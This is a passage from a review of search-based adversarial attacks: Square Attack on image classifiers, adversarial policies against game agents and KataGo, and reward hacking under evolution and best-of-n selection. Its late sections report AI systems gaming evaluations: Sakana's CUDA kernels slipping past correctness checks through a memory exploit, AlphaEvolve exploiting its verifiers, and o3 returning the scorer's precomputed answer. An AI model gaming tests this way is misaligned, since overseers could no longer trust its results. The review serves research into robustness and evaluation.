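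The solid color helps because gradients tend to be similar across neighboring pixels, so changes in the same direction add up, while changes in random directions mostly cancel. In the ideal case of a constant gradient, the effect of a solid square grows with its area, h², while the effect of a square with random signs grows only with its side, h. A solid square 50 pixels wide would then have roughly fifty times the effect of a random one.

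These arguments concern the first layer of the network and an idealized gradient, so they can't be used to predict how much the final scores will move. The ablation is better evidence, and it shows a modest advantage for squares, which needed 73 queries compared with 93 for rectangles. The attack also worked about as well on networks with dilated convolutions, whose filters have gaps between the pixels they read, averaging 48 to 86 queries. Compact patches of one color seem to matter more than an exact fit to the filters.

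Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that random search with independent signs inside each square eventually reaches a point where the gradient is close to zero, provided the loss is smooth and there is no limit on the changes. The proof doesn't cover solid squares, which needed half as many queries as squares with independent signs.

### Against attackers with full access

Andriushchenko and colleagues also compared Square Attack with white-box attacks on models that were hard to fool. One was a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, to withstand ℓ∞ changes. Under an ℓ2 limit, the network has masked gradients, and PGD does badly against it. The table shows robust accuracy at three ℓ2 limits.

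| Attack | ε = 2.0 | ε = 2.5 | ε = 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, one start | 79.6% | 69.2% | 57.6% |
| PGD, 100 starts | 59.8% | 36.0% | 12.7% |
| SignHunter | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| SimBA | 87.6% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| Bandits | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| Square Attack | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

When tested only with PGD, even from 100 starting points, the network appeared to classify 36.0% of digits correctly under the worst change of size 2.5. A single run of Square Attack, with up to 10,000 queries, lowered that to 2.4%, so the true figure is no higher than 2.4%.

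Gradient-free attacks did not always work well, however. SignHunter barely lowered the network's accuracy because it changes every pixel by the same small amount, while strong attacks under an ℓ2 limit tend to concentrate their changes in a few places. SimBA did worse than a single run of PGD, and Bandits did only about as well as PGD with 100 starts. A defender who had tested against PGD, which uses gradients, and SignHunter, which doesn't, would still have greatly overestimated the network's robustness.

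The same MNIST network was also a public benchmark under the ℓ∞ limit it was trained for. Many researchers had tried to lower its accuracy, mostly with white-box attacks and with no limit on computation. The best earlier attack lowered it to 88.13%, and Square Attack lowered it to 88.25%. On a second benchmark, a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, Square Attack lowered accuracy to 92.58%, beating the white-box record of 93.33%.

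These two results took far more queries than the ImageNet attacks. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the search 50 times on each image with 20,000 queries each time, for a total of up to a million queries per image. The digits are also small gray images, which makes the search easier than it is on color photographs.

Square Attack can also save an evaluator from running PGD many times. Clean Logit Pairing and Logit Squeezing are two defenses that add a penalty on the network's scores during training. On MNIST, one run of PGD left them with 62.4% and 70.6% accuracy. Earlier researchers had broken both, but they needed up to 10,000 restarts of PGD to get accuracy down to 4.1% and 5.0%. One run of Square Attack with 20,000 queries reduced it to 6.1% and 2.6%. Following gradients did lead to adversarial examples here, but only from rare starting points. On the CIFAR-10 version of Logit Squeezing,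 PGD with 100 restarts was still the stronger attack, leaving 1.7% accuracy compared with 7.2% for Square Attack.

The largest gap between accuracy under PGD and under Square Attack came from post-averaging, a defense that averages a network's predictions over random points around the image. Its ImageNet model kept 76.1% accuracy under PGD but 0.4% under Square Attack.

### Transformers and adversarially trained models

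Since 2020, many vision systems have moved from convolutional networks to transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another. Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, tested Square Attack on one such transformer, ViT-B/16, with ε = 0.05. The attack fooled the model on 99.9% of images, with an average of 204 queries and a median of 102. The median on the convolutional Inception-v3 was 31. They attribute the difference to the stripes the attack starts with, which suit convolutional networks. This fits the ablation, where the starting pattern had its largest effect on the median, but they did not try a different start on the transformer.

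Their own attack, RIBA, uses a small neural network that learns during the attack which changes are likely to work. On ViT-B/16, it had a lower median than Square Attack (79 queries) but a higher average (311). On Inception-v3, Square Attack did better on both measures, although RIBA needed fewer queries on the hardest 5% of images. RIBA also makes 160 training updates for every query, so its query savings on some images require much more computation. After seven years, a more sophisticated method of choosing changes roughly matches random squares on ImageNet.

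Random search also works when the attacker can change pixels completely but only over a small area. *STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) draws thin colored rectangles at random places and angles. The attack tries 25 rectangles, keeps the best one, and repeats until the rectangles cover about 2% of the image. It then removes them one at a time and looks for better replacements. Within 10,000 queries, this fooled ResNet-50 on 98.4% of images and ViT-B/16 on 95.2%. The rectangles are plainly visible, so these figures can't be compared directly with those for Square Attack.

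The closest rival was IMPACT, which evolves irregular patches. When Gupta and colleagues ran both on the same hardware against ResNet-50, IMPACT succeeded on 95.8% of images and needed nearly the same number of queries as the random rectangles (839 on average, against 796). But it took 22.53 seconds per image, compared with 0.22 for the rectangles. The area limits weren't quite equal, because the rectangles' 2% limit applied to the average across a batch, so some images could exceed it. That might explain a few percentage points of success, but hardly a hundred-fold difference in time. IMPACT did better at forcing a particular wrong label on ResNet-50, with a published success rate of 57.8%, compared with 43.0% for the rectangles.

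All of these targets were undefended. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) ran black-box attacks on adversarially trained ImageNet models at ε = 4/255, with very different results. Against a ResNet-50, Square Attack succeeded on 16.05% of images, while AutoAttack, a standard suite made up mostly of gradient attacks, succeeded on 43.84%. Against Swin-L, a much larger transformer with stronger training, the rates were 8.65% and 25.98%. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, so it should do at least as well, but the gradient attacks presumably explain why the gaps are this wide.

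Square Attack was still several times as successful as any other black-box attack in that comparison. The next best had a 4.29% success rate on the ResNet-50. Most of the others were transfer attacks using ordinary substitute models, whose adversarial examples rarely worked on a robust target. When Djilani and colleagues gave one of these attacks substitutes that were adversarially trained, like the target, its success rate on Swin-L rose from 1.26% to 12.55%, higher than Square Attack's.

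Better-shaped regions help a little against such models. Oe, Yamamura and colleagues (2025), in *Superpixel Attack*, replaced squares with superpixels, clusters of nearby pixels with similar colors, and flipped the change in one cluster at a time. On 19 ImageNet models, most of them robust, this raised the success rate by an average of 2.10 points over the best earlier attack at 1,000 queries. (Their rates look much higher than those in *RobustBlack*, with 46.70% for Square Attack on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, because they count images that the model got wrong before the attack began.)

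On most of the robust models in that test, Square Attack did slightly worse than Parsimonious, an older attack confined to a fixed grid. On an ordinary ResNet-50 it did much better, at 84.64% to 72.04%. Its stripes and freely placed squares seem to exploit weaknesses that adversarial training largely removes.

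## Game-playing agents beaten by weak opponents

A game-playing agent makes a long series of decisions, each of which affects what it sees next, whereas an image classifier makes one decision about one picture. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns an observation into an action. Developers often train policies by reinforcement learning, in which the agent plays many games and training adjusts its network to make actions that led to reward more likely.

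An attacker can try to make a policy fail by altering its observations before they reach the network, much as in the attacks on images. This is often unrealistic. A pedestrian can step in front of a self-driving car but can't change individual pixels in its camera feed. The attacker can instead play against the agent using only legal moves and look for behavior that makes it blunder.

### Noise in the observations

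*Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) applied gradient attacks from image classification to agents that play four Atari games. A policy gives each action a probability, as a classifier gives each label a score, so an attacker can use the sign of the gradient to make the agent's preferred action less likely. The attacks worked on agents trained with each of the three methods tested. Kos (2017) reported in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* that adversarial examples were about ten times as effective as random noise against such agents.

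Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, got a better result from noise. They attacked agents in two simple control tasks: balancing a pole on a moving cart, and driving an underpowered car up a hill. Each agent had a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from each action. At every time step, the noise attack works like this:

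1. Draw some random noise within the limit and add it to the agent's observation.
2. Find out which action the agent would choose on seeing the altered observation.
3. Use the value function to estimate how good that action would be in the true situation.
4. Repeat several times, and keep the noise that leads to the worst action.

The noise attack reduced the agents' rewards more than the gradient-sign attack from the Atari work did. It was also more effective than an attack that took one gradient step for each of the noise attack's samples and used the final observation. But it was less effective than Pattanaik and colleagues' own gradient attack, which is designed to make the worst action more likely rather than the best action less likely. That attack tests several random distances along the gradient and uses the value function to choose among them.

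The noise probably did well because the attacker checked every candidate before using it. The gradient-sign attack has no such check, and making the best action less likely may only push the agent to its second-best action. A gradient attack with a better objective and the same check beat the noise. The observations in these two tasks also contain only a few numbers, so a handful of random draws covers the possibilities fairly well. An Atari screen has thousands of pixels, which may be why noise did so badly there. The noise attack relied on the victim's own value function, so it was not a black-box attack.

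### Opponents that win by falling over

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained opponents to attack game-playing agents, rather than altering the agents' observations directly. The victims were simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play, in which an agent improves by playing against copies or older versions of itself. The attacker could see the victim's actions but not its weights, and the victim did not learn during the attack.

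A victim that never changes is, from the opponent's side, just part of the environment:

T_α(s, a_α) = T(s, a_α, a_ν), with a_ν drawn from π_ν(· | s)

Here, s is the state of the game, a_α is the attacker's action, a_ν is the victim's action, π_ν is the victim's policy, and T gives the next state. Because the victim's action depends only on the state, the attacker can treat the victim as part of the game's rules, which leaves a one-player problem that ordinary reinforcement learning can solve. Gleave and colleagues used a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization, with a positive reward for winning and a negative one for losing or drawing. Training took 20 million time steps, or about eight hours on four processor cores. This was less than 3% of the time steps used to train the victims.

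In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time, while one trained against this runner won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It fell into a contorted position on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner by making the runner's observations always show the blocker in a typical starting position. This hurt the runner against an ordinary blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%. Against the contorted blocker, however, the blinded runner won 99% of the time. The contorted blocker had therefore been winning because the sight of its posture disrupted the runner's network, as an adversarial example would, and not because it physically obstructed the runner.

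The method did less well in other games. In sumo wrestling, a player who falls loses at once, so the opponent learned to kneel in the center of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of bouts while trying to tackle it. The opponent won 62% and 45% of bouts against two other victims, less than the best ordinary opponents did. The method did badly in a version of sumo with four-legged robots. Gleave and colleagues suspect this is because the opponent controls fewer of the numbers the victim observes (15 for the position of a four-legged body, 24 for a humanoid one), but the two kinds of robot differ in many other ways.

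The researchers also trained the runner further against the contorted blocker, which cut the blocker's win rate to about 10%. But when they repeated the attack on the retrained runner, the new blocker won at least as often as the first had. It lay flat on the ground and tripped the runner, so the extra training may have removed the original confusion and left a more ordinary weakness.

### Beating KataGo

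These robots were not especially skilled, so their failures might have reflected poor training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) therefore attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search uses the network to explore possible continuations. Search is measured in visits per move, and Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman above 128 visits.

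The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. The attacker trained a much smaller network from random weights, using only that network's own moves in games against a frozen KataGo. When the smaller network looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against later versions, and finally against versions with more and more search.

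The first successful opponent won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass when KataGo rated its own position as far ahead. The opponent then passed too, which ended the game with the opponent ahead under the scoring rules used in KataGo's training. When Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, this opponent lost every game.

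They then trained a new opponent against the patched program. It found a different trick, which also worked on KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

Extra search helps KataGo, but not enough to be a practical defense. At ten million visits, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

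The opponent places a small group of stones and lures KataGo into surrounding it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The opponent then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A human could escape by capturing the small group inside the ring in time.

The opponent took 2,223 GPU-days to train, which Wang and colleagues estimated was 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. A later estimate of KataGo's training computation lowers this to 10%. Although the opponent beats KataGo, which beats every human professional, it plays Go poorly. It ranked at about the level of a novice on a public server, and amateurs beat it.

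People can also copy the strategy. One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the trained opponent's games and then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the same server, without computer help. He won even after giving the program nine free stones at the start, which is a huge advantage. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits. The trained opponent had never practiced against Leela Zero and won only 6.1% of their games. The programs therefore share a general tendency to misjudge ring-shaped groups, which a person can exploit by adapting to each program.

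### Defending Go programs

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the original opponent won none of 50 games against the retrained KataGo at 32 visits. After more training against the new versions, the opponent won 47% of games even when KataGo used 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defense and two others. One was a longer process of training an attacker and a defender in turn, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the blind spot came from the way convolutional networks process a board. They then trained new opponents against each defended program.

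| Defended program | Visits per move | New opponent's win rate | Opponent's training cost, as a share of the program's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
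| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

All but one of these opponents used some form of the ring attack. The exception, in the top row, got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason and then relied on a rule against repeating positions to stop KataGo from recapturing. The attacker's compute looks high in the last row because the transformer had received little training and because most of that compute went into the original attack on KataGo, which Tseng and colleagues used as a starting point.

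The defenses did make attacks harder. The opponent that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But the nine rounds also weakened the network's play somewhat. The original, undefended KataGo network beat the hardened one in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits.

Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the agent to defend against them. But the defense learned from each round did not carry over well to the next variation, even when the difference looked trivial to a human player. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, if someone finds a way to generate them with less computation. They also cite ResTNet, a 2024 hybrid of convolutional network and transformer, which is more robust against ring positions but still vulnerable.

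### How much of this is simple search?

The opponents that beat the robots and KataGo were trained with reinforcement learning, which is more elaborate than simple search because it follows gradients through the attacker's own network. The training against KataGo also used a tree search and a staged series of victims. In both cases the attacker needed only the victim's outputs, so these results show that an attack can succeed without the victim's gradients. They do not show that crude trial and error is enough.

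Both teams also tried crude opponents. Gleave and colleagues tested one that moved at random and one that didn't move. Each won 30% to 50% of penalty shootouts, but less than 1% of games in sumo or against the runner. So most victims could cope with strange behavior unless someone had optimized it against them.

In Go, an early KataGo network, about a quarter of the way through training and playing without search, lost every game to an opponent that played random legal moves. The final network, also without search, lost 45% of its games as black to an opponent that played random moves near the edge of the board. Many such wins depended on the bonus points that white gets for moving second. When the final network used search with four or more visits per move, none of the crude opponents did well against it.

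These opponents followed fixed rules and learned nothing from their losses, so their failure isn't evidence against evolutionary search. Evolved players have won by exploiting bugs in the games themselves. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes an evolutionary search called MADRID, which looks for situations in which a trained agent does badly. It uses quality-diversity search, which keeps the best candidate of each of many types, and it needs neither gradients nor a trained opponent. The thesis presents MADRID as faster and more general than the attack on KataGo, but finding a situation that an agent handles badly is easier than playing a whole game and steering a strong agent into one.

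### Failures that random testing misses

Random trials are sometimes much too slow, even when the tester controls the starting conditions. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) looked for rare failures in two kinds of agent. One drove a simulated car and failed if it hit a wall. The other controlled a humanoid robot and failed if it fell over. The tester could choose the shape of the track or the robot's starting pose, but only from the range of conditions the agent would normally face.

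The usual test draws starting conditions at random and counts failures. With a typical humanoid agent, this took an average of 110,000 episodes to find one fall, while the agent's entire training had taken fewer than 300,000. A test of 30,000 episodes would have a 76% chance of finding no falls.

Uesato and colleagues trained a second network to predict failures. Because the finished agent almost never failed, they used records from earlier in its training, when it failed more often. Their search then went as follows:

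1. Draw a large number of random starting conditions (1,000 for the car or 10,000 for the humanoid).
2. Use the predictor to estimate the chance of failure from each.
3. Run the agent only from the condition with the highest estimate.
4. If the agent succeeds, draw a new set and try again.

The table gives the median results for five agents of each kind. The speedups are medians of the five individual ratios, so they differ slightly from the ratios of the medians in the previous two columns.

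| Agent | Episodes to find a failure, random testing | Episodes to find a failure, with predictor | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

Training the predictor took 70 minutes, and with it the humanoid search took 6 minutes instead of 77 hours. The predictor also helped compare agents. When Uesato and colleagues tested 50 versions of the humanoid agent at random, 36 never failed, which left no way to rank those 36. The version they chose with the predictor's help was more than three times as reliable as the one they chose by random testing.

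Both tests used random proposals and no gradients from the agent, but in one, a predictor ranked thousands of candidates before the tester ran an episode on any of them. When the predictor ranked 1,000 humanoid poses per round instead of 10,000, the median rose from 33 episodes to 173.

Replaying the starting conditions that had caused failures during training was simpler and brought the humanoid median down to about 10,000 episodes. But one of the five agents had learned to handle all of those conditions and still failed on others. The predictor has a similar weakness, since it depends on the finished agent failing in much the same situations as its earlier versions.

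Random search in the style of Square Attack would have worked poorly here, because Uesato and colleagues recorded only whether the agent failed. Nearly every try gave the same result, so the search could not distinguish tries where the agent almost failed from tries where it succeeded easily.

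## Rewards exploited by evolution and by best-of-n selection

The attackers of image classifiers and Go programs used search to make a model fail. Engineers also use search to find things they want, such as a walking robot or a faster program, by trying many candidates and keeping those that score best on some measure. If a worthless candidate can also score well, the search may settle on it, even if nobody is trying to attack the measure. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the measure's designer did not intend.

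### Evolved loopholes

In evolutionary search, the fitness function determines which candidates reproduce. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected 32 accounts of surprising results from researchers in the field, many involving fitness functions with loopholes. They chose the best stories from 90 submissions, so the collection can't show how often such results occur. But they think the most common surprise is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they actually selected.

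In 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures made of connected blocks that could walk, using their average speed over ten simulated seconds as the fitness function. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and picked up speed by falling over. Peter Krcah later tried to evolve jumping in similar creatures, and measured how high each creature's center of gravity rose. Some creatures scored well by being tall towers that never moved. He then measured how far the block that started lowest got from the ground. This produced creatures with a heavy head on a long, thin pole, which toppled head first and swung their foot into the air. Some scored nearly ten times as high as the earlier jumpers.

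Evolved software has exploited tests in the same way. GenProg repairs faulty programs by mutating their code and keeping the versions that pass the most tests. Researchers tried it on a faulty sorting program, using tests that checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg's solution always returned an empty list, which counts as in order. In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the tests then gave every candidate a perfect score.

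Charles Ofria's experiment came closest to an attack on a defense. He wanted to stop self-copying programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, he measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and removed it if it was faster than its parent. The rates rose anyway, because the test environment always used the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same distribution as the normal ones. The programs evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up copying, so some fast ones passed the test by luck. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the main environment.

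The scores were the only information these searches had about how the test worked. Mutation produced many variants, and some of the wrong ones passed. How soon a search finds a kind of solution depends partly on how common that kind is. Lehman and colleagues describe wheeled robots that evolved to reach a light by spinning towards it, although the experimenters had expected them to steer. Spinning was a legitimate solution, and a very large share of the possible settings produced it, while steering needed a delicate balance. The same reasoning probably applies to loopholes, since a program needs much less code to return an empty list than to sort correctly.

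### A scoring bug in Qbert

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, used an evolution strategy from the 1970s to train networks to play eight Atari games. Each network had about 1.7 million weights and chose joystick movements from the pixels on the screen. One round of training went like this:

1. Make 798 copies of the current network and add different random noise to the weights of each.
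2. Play one game with each copy and record the score.
3. Average the noise from the 50 copies with the highest scores, giving more weight to the better ones.
4. Add this average to the current network's weights and start again.

In the game Qbert, the player jumps between platforms to complete a level. One trained network completed the first level and then kept jumping, seemingly at random. The game did not move on to the next level, and the platforms blinked while the score climbed to nearly a million before time ran out. Lehman and colleagues report that the previous record was around 24,000 and that even the game's original developers had not known about the bug.

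The exploit was unreliable. When Chrabaszcz and colleagues ran the same network from 30 slightly different starting conditions, it scored low in 22 of them. The best of their three training runs on Qbert averaged 263,242 points, apparently because of the bug, while the other two averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

They also found a network that lured an enemy into following it off the edge of the platforms, over and over, instead of completing the level. Killing the enemy earned enough points to win back the life that the player lost by jumping. (Lehman and colleagues give a different explanation, that the game failed to count the lost life.)

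These results came from wider research into whether evolution could replace gradients in training. In *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI showed that an evolution strategy could compete with the leading reinforcement learning methods on Atari games and simulated robots. Their version uses the scores to estimate a gradient, much as SPSA does for images. The older method, which just averages the best copies, did about as well. When Chrabaszcz and colleagues compared the two in 24 pairs of training runs, the older method did significantly better in 9 and significantly worse in 7.

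Even plain random search sometimes worked. Chrabaszcz and colleagues cite a 2017 paper in which it beat carefully designed algorithms on some Atari games. Mania, Guy and Recht reported in *Simple Random Search Provides a Competitive Approach to Reinforcement Learning* (2018) that a random search over linear policies needed no more data than leading methods to learn simulated walking tasks.

Evolution strategies also failed in ways that more training did not fix. In most Seaquest runs, the network settled on diving to the bottom of the sea and shooting left and right until the oxygen ran out. The Qbert exploit may have come from the scoring as well as the search. Reinforcement learning researchers sometimes cap the reward for any single event. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not, and they say this drew their networks towards whatever earned the most points, sometimes to the detriment of the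 game's main objective.

### Language models as mutation operators

Newer evolutionary searches replace random mutation with a language model that reads earlier candidates and writes new ones. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced one such system, the AI CUDA Engineer. It writes CUDA kernels, small programs that run calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips. The company claimed that the system's kernels often ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard versions in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library.

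Outside analysts could not confirm the speedups, and Sakana AI soon apologized, as Halfacree (2025) reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Sakana AI had already caught it cheating once before the announcement, when kernels reused results from an earlier PyTorch run. The company threw out the affected results but missed the memory exploit.

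The company's researchers later published a revised account, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). It describes a search that works in rounds. In each round, the system gives language models up to five earlier kernels that produced correct results, ordered from slowest to fastest, and the models write eight new ones. Other language models pick the four that seem most likely to be correct. The system then runs those four on a graphics chip and adds the results to its archive.

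On 200 tasks from KernelBench, the usual benchmark for this work, the kernels were on average 3.13 times as fast as the PyTorch versions. Excluding tasks with exploitable flaws lowered the average to 1.49. Some kernels showed fake speedups of 50 to 120 times. In some tasks the correct outputs were so close to zero that rounding errors could exceed them, and in others the outputs barely changed between tests. Some of the PyTorch programs used for comparison were also needlessly slow. Lange and colleagues built a new benchmark that tests each kernel on varied inputs and measures its speed in several ways. Their search still found real improvements under these stricter tests, with kernels up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch's.

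Another remedy is to cap the reward for a fake result. *CUDA Agent* (2026), which cites the hacking in Sakana AI's work, describes a system trained by reinforcement learning to write kernels. The reward is one of four values between −1 and 3, based on correctness and speed, and this worked much better than using the speedup itself as the reward. A fake hundredfold speedup can still get the highest of these values, but no more.

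Mathematicians have run into the same problem with AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs with language models. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system exploited flaws in the programs that checked its answers. For example, some problems require a function to be positive everywhere, but a computer can check only a finite number of points. A search can then find functions that are positive at every point checked but negative somewhere in between. The system also exploited checks done by cheap, unreliable language models.

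The language model may contribute as much to these exploits as the evolutionary search does. In an example from METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), OpenAI's o3 model had to write a fast kernel, with no evolutionary search involved. It wrote code that found and returned the correct answer the scoring program had already computed. A random mutation would be very unlikely to produce such code, but a model that has learned how scoring programs work can write it directly.

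### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection is the simplest way to optimize a language model's answers. It draws n answers and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest, without any mutation or any training of the language model. The reward model is a network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Its predictions are imperfect, so drawing more answers raises the chance of selecting one that it overrates.

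Researchers often measure how far such a process has moved from the original model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = E[ log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ]

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives answer y, π(y) is the probability that y comes out of the selection process, and the average is over the selected answers. For best-of-n selection there is a simple formula, using natural logarithms:

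KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To see where this comes from, let u be the share of the model's own answers that score lower than a given answer. For a single random answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n answers falls below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so the density of the best answer's u is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is then

∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

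The derivation assumes that two answers never tie. When ties or repeated answers are common, the formula gives only an upper limit on the KL. For example, if a model always gives the same answer, the KL is zero no matter how many times someone samples it.

The divergence grows slowly. It is 1.40 at n = 10 and 5.91 at n = 1,000, and each further tenfold increase in the number of answers adds about 2.3.

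### Proxy and gold rewards

Measuring how selection goes wrong is difficult because people would have to judge a huge number of answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then used most of the comparisons to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Finally, they selected or trained for high proxy scores and measured how the gold score changed.

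The gold score rose at first and then fell, although the proxy score kept rising. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves to the gold score:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − β·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β·log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy's size and training data. In both curves, α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly further optimization eventually lowers it. The reinforcement learning curve probably doesn't hold for very small d, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero.

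The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). The last column below uses α = 1 and β = 0.2, which are invented values for illustration.

| Answers drawn (n) | KL | d | Gold score if α = 1, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

In this example, the gain peaks at about 1,400 answers per question. Going on to 60,000 loses only about 7% of the gain, because the extra draws add little divergence. Losing all of it would take about 200 billion answers.

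Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold scores well. This is stronger evidence for the curve than a good fit to the data they used to choose it.

Best-of-n selection improves the gold score at a lower KL divergence than reinforcement learning does, and it also over-optimizes at a lower divergence. This comparison is of limited use because reinforcement learning changes the model in many ways that are unrelated to the reward but add to the divergence. Gao and colleagues found the two methods much more alike when they compared them at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores and reached a higher peak gold score. Best-of-n selection therefore exploited the reward model in much the same way as gradient-based training, even though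 it uses no gradients.

Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mostly because of unusual answers, for which the proxy's training data was a poor guide. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and noise are both normally distributed. Selecting for a high proxy score then raises both in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, half of the gain in proxy score is a gain in gold score. The gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls.

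Larger proxies and more training data both helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model did not over-optimize more. The gold score peaked at almost the same divergence whether the model producing the answers had 1.2 billion or 6 billion parameters.

The experiment's main weakness is that the gold score is itself only a model's output. Gao and colleagues point out that real reward models also have errors caused by labelers who misjudge what people want, and that proxy and gold models may share errors that people would notice. They thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

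### Later work on over-optimization

Some newer training methods that learn directly from people's preferences, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods when GPT-4's preferences serve as the gold score. A quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well, so the data could not determine which shape is right.

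Gao and colleagues had no clear formula for how the amount of preference data affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. They assume that the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the reward model learns from M comparisons and the KL divergence is at most K, the average gain in quality is at most

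σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to the question at hand. The best of N independent normal draws is, on average, about σ√(2 log N) above the mean, and a divergence of K allows roughly the best of eᴷ draws. But M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. The comparisons reveal nothing about any other answer, so selecting harder can't help beyond that point.

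This ceiling rises very slowly with the number of comparisons. If every answer were relevant to every question, going from 600 to 300,000 would raise it by only 37%. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow as log(pM). In best-of-n selection, K is close to log n − 1, so by this rule n could grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

The experiment testing the theory used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. It varied the training data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and measured the best gold score reachable with up to 8,192 answers per question. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, while one based on √M explained 80.3% and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. But log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the experiment supports slow growth in the gains more strongly than it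 supports the exact formula. The square root had a clearer advantage with the two larger proxies.

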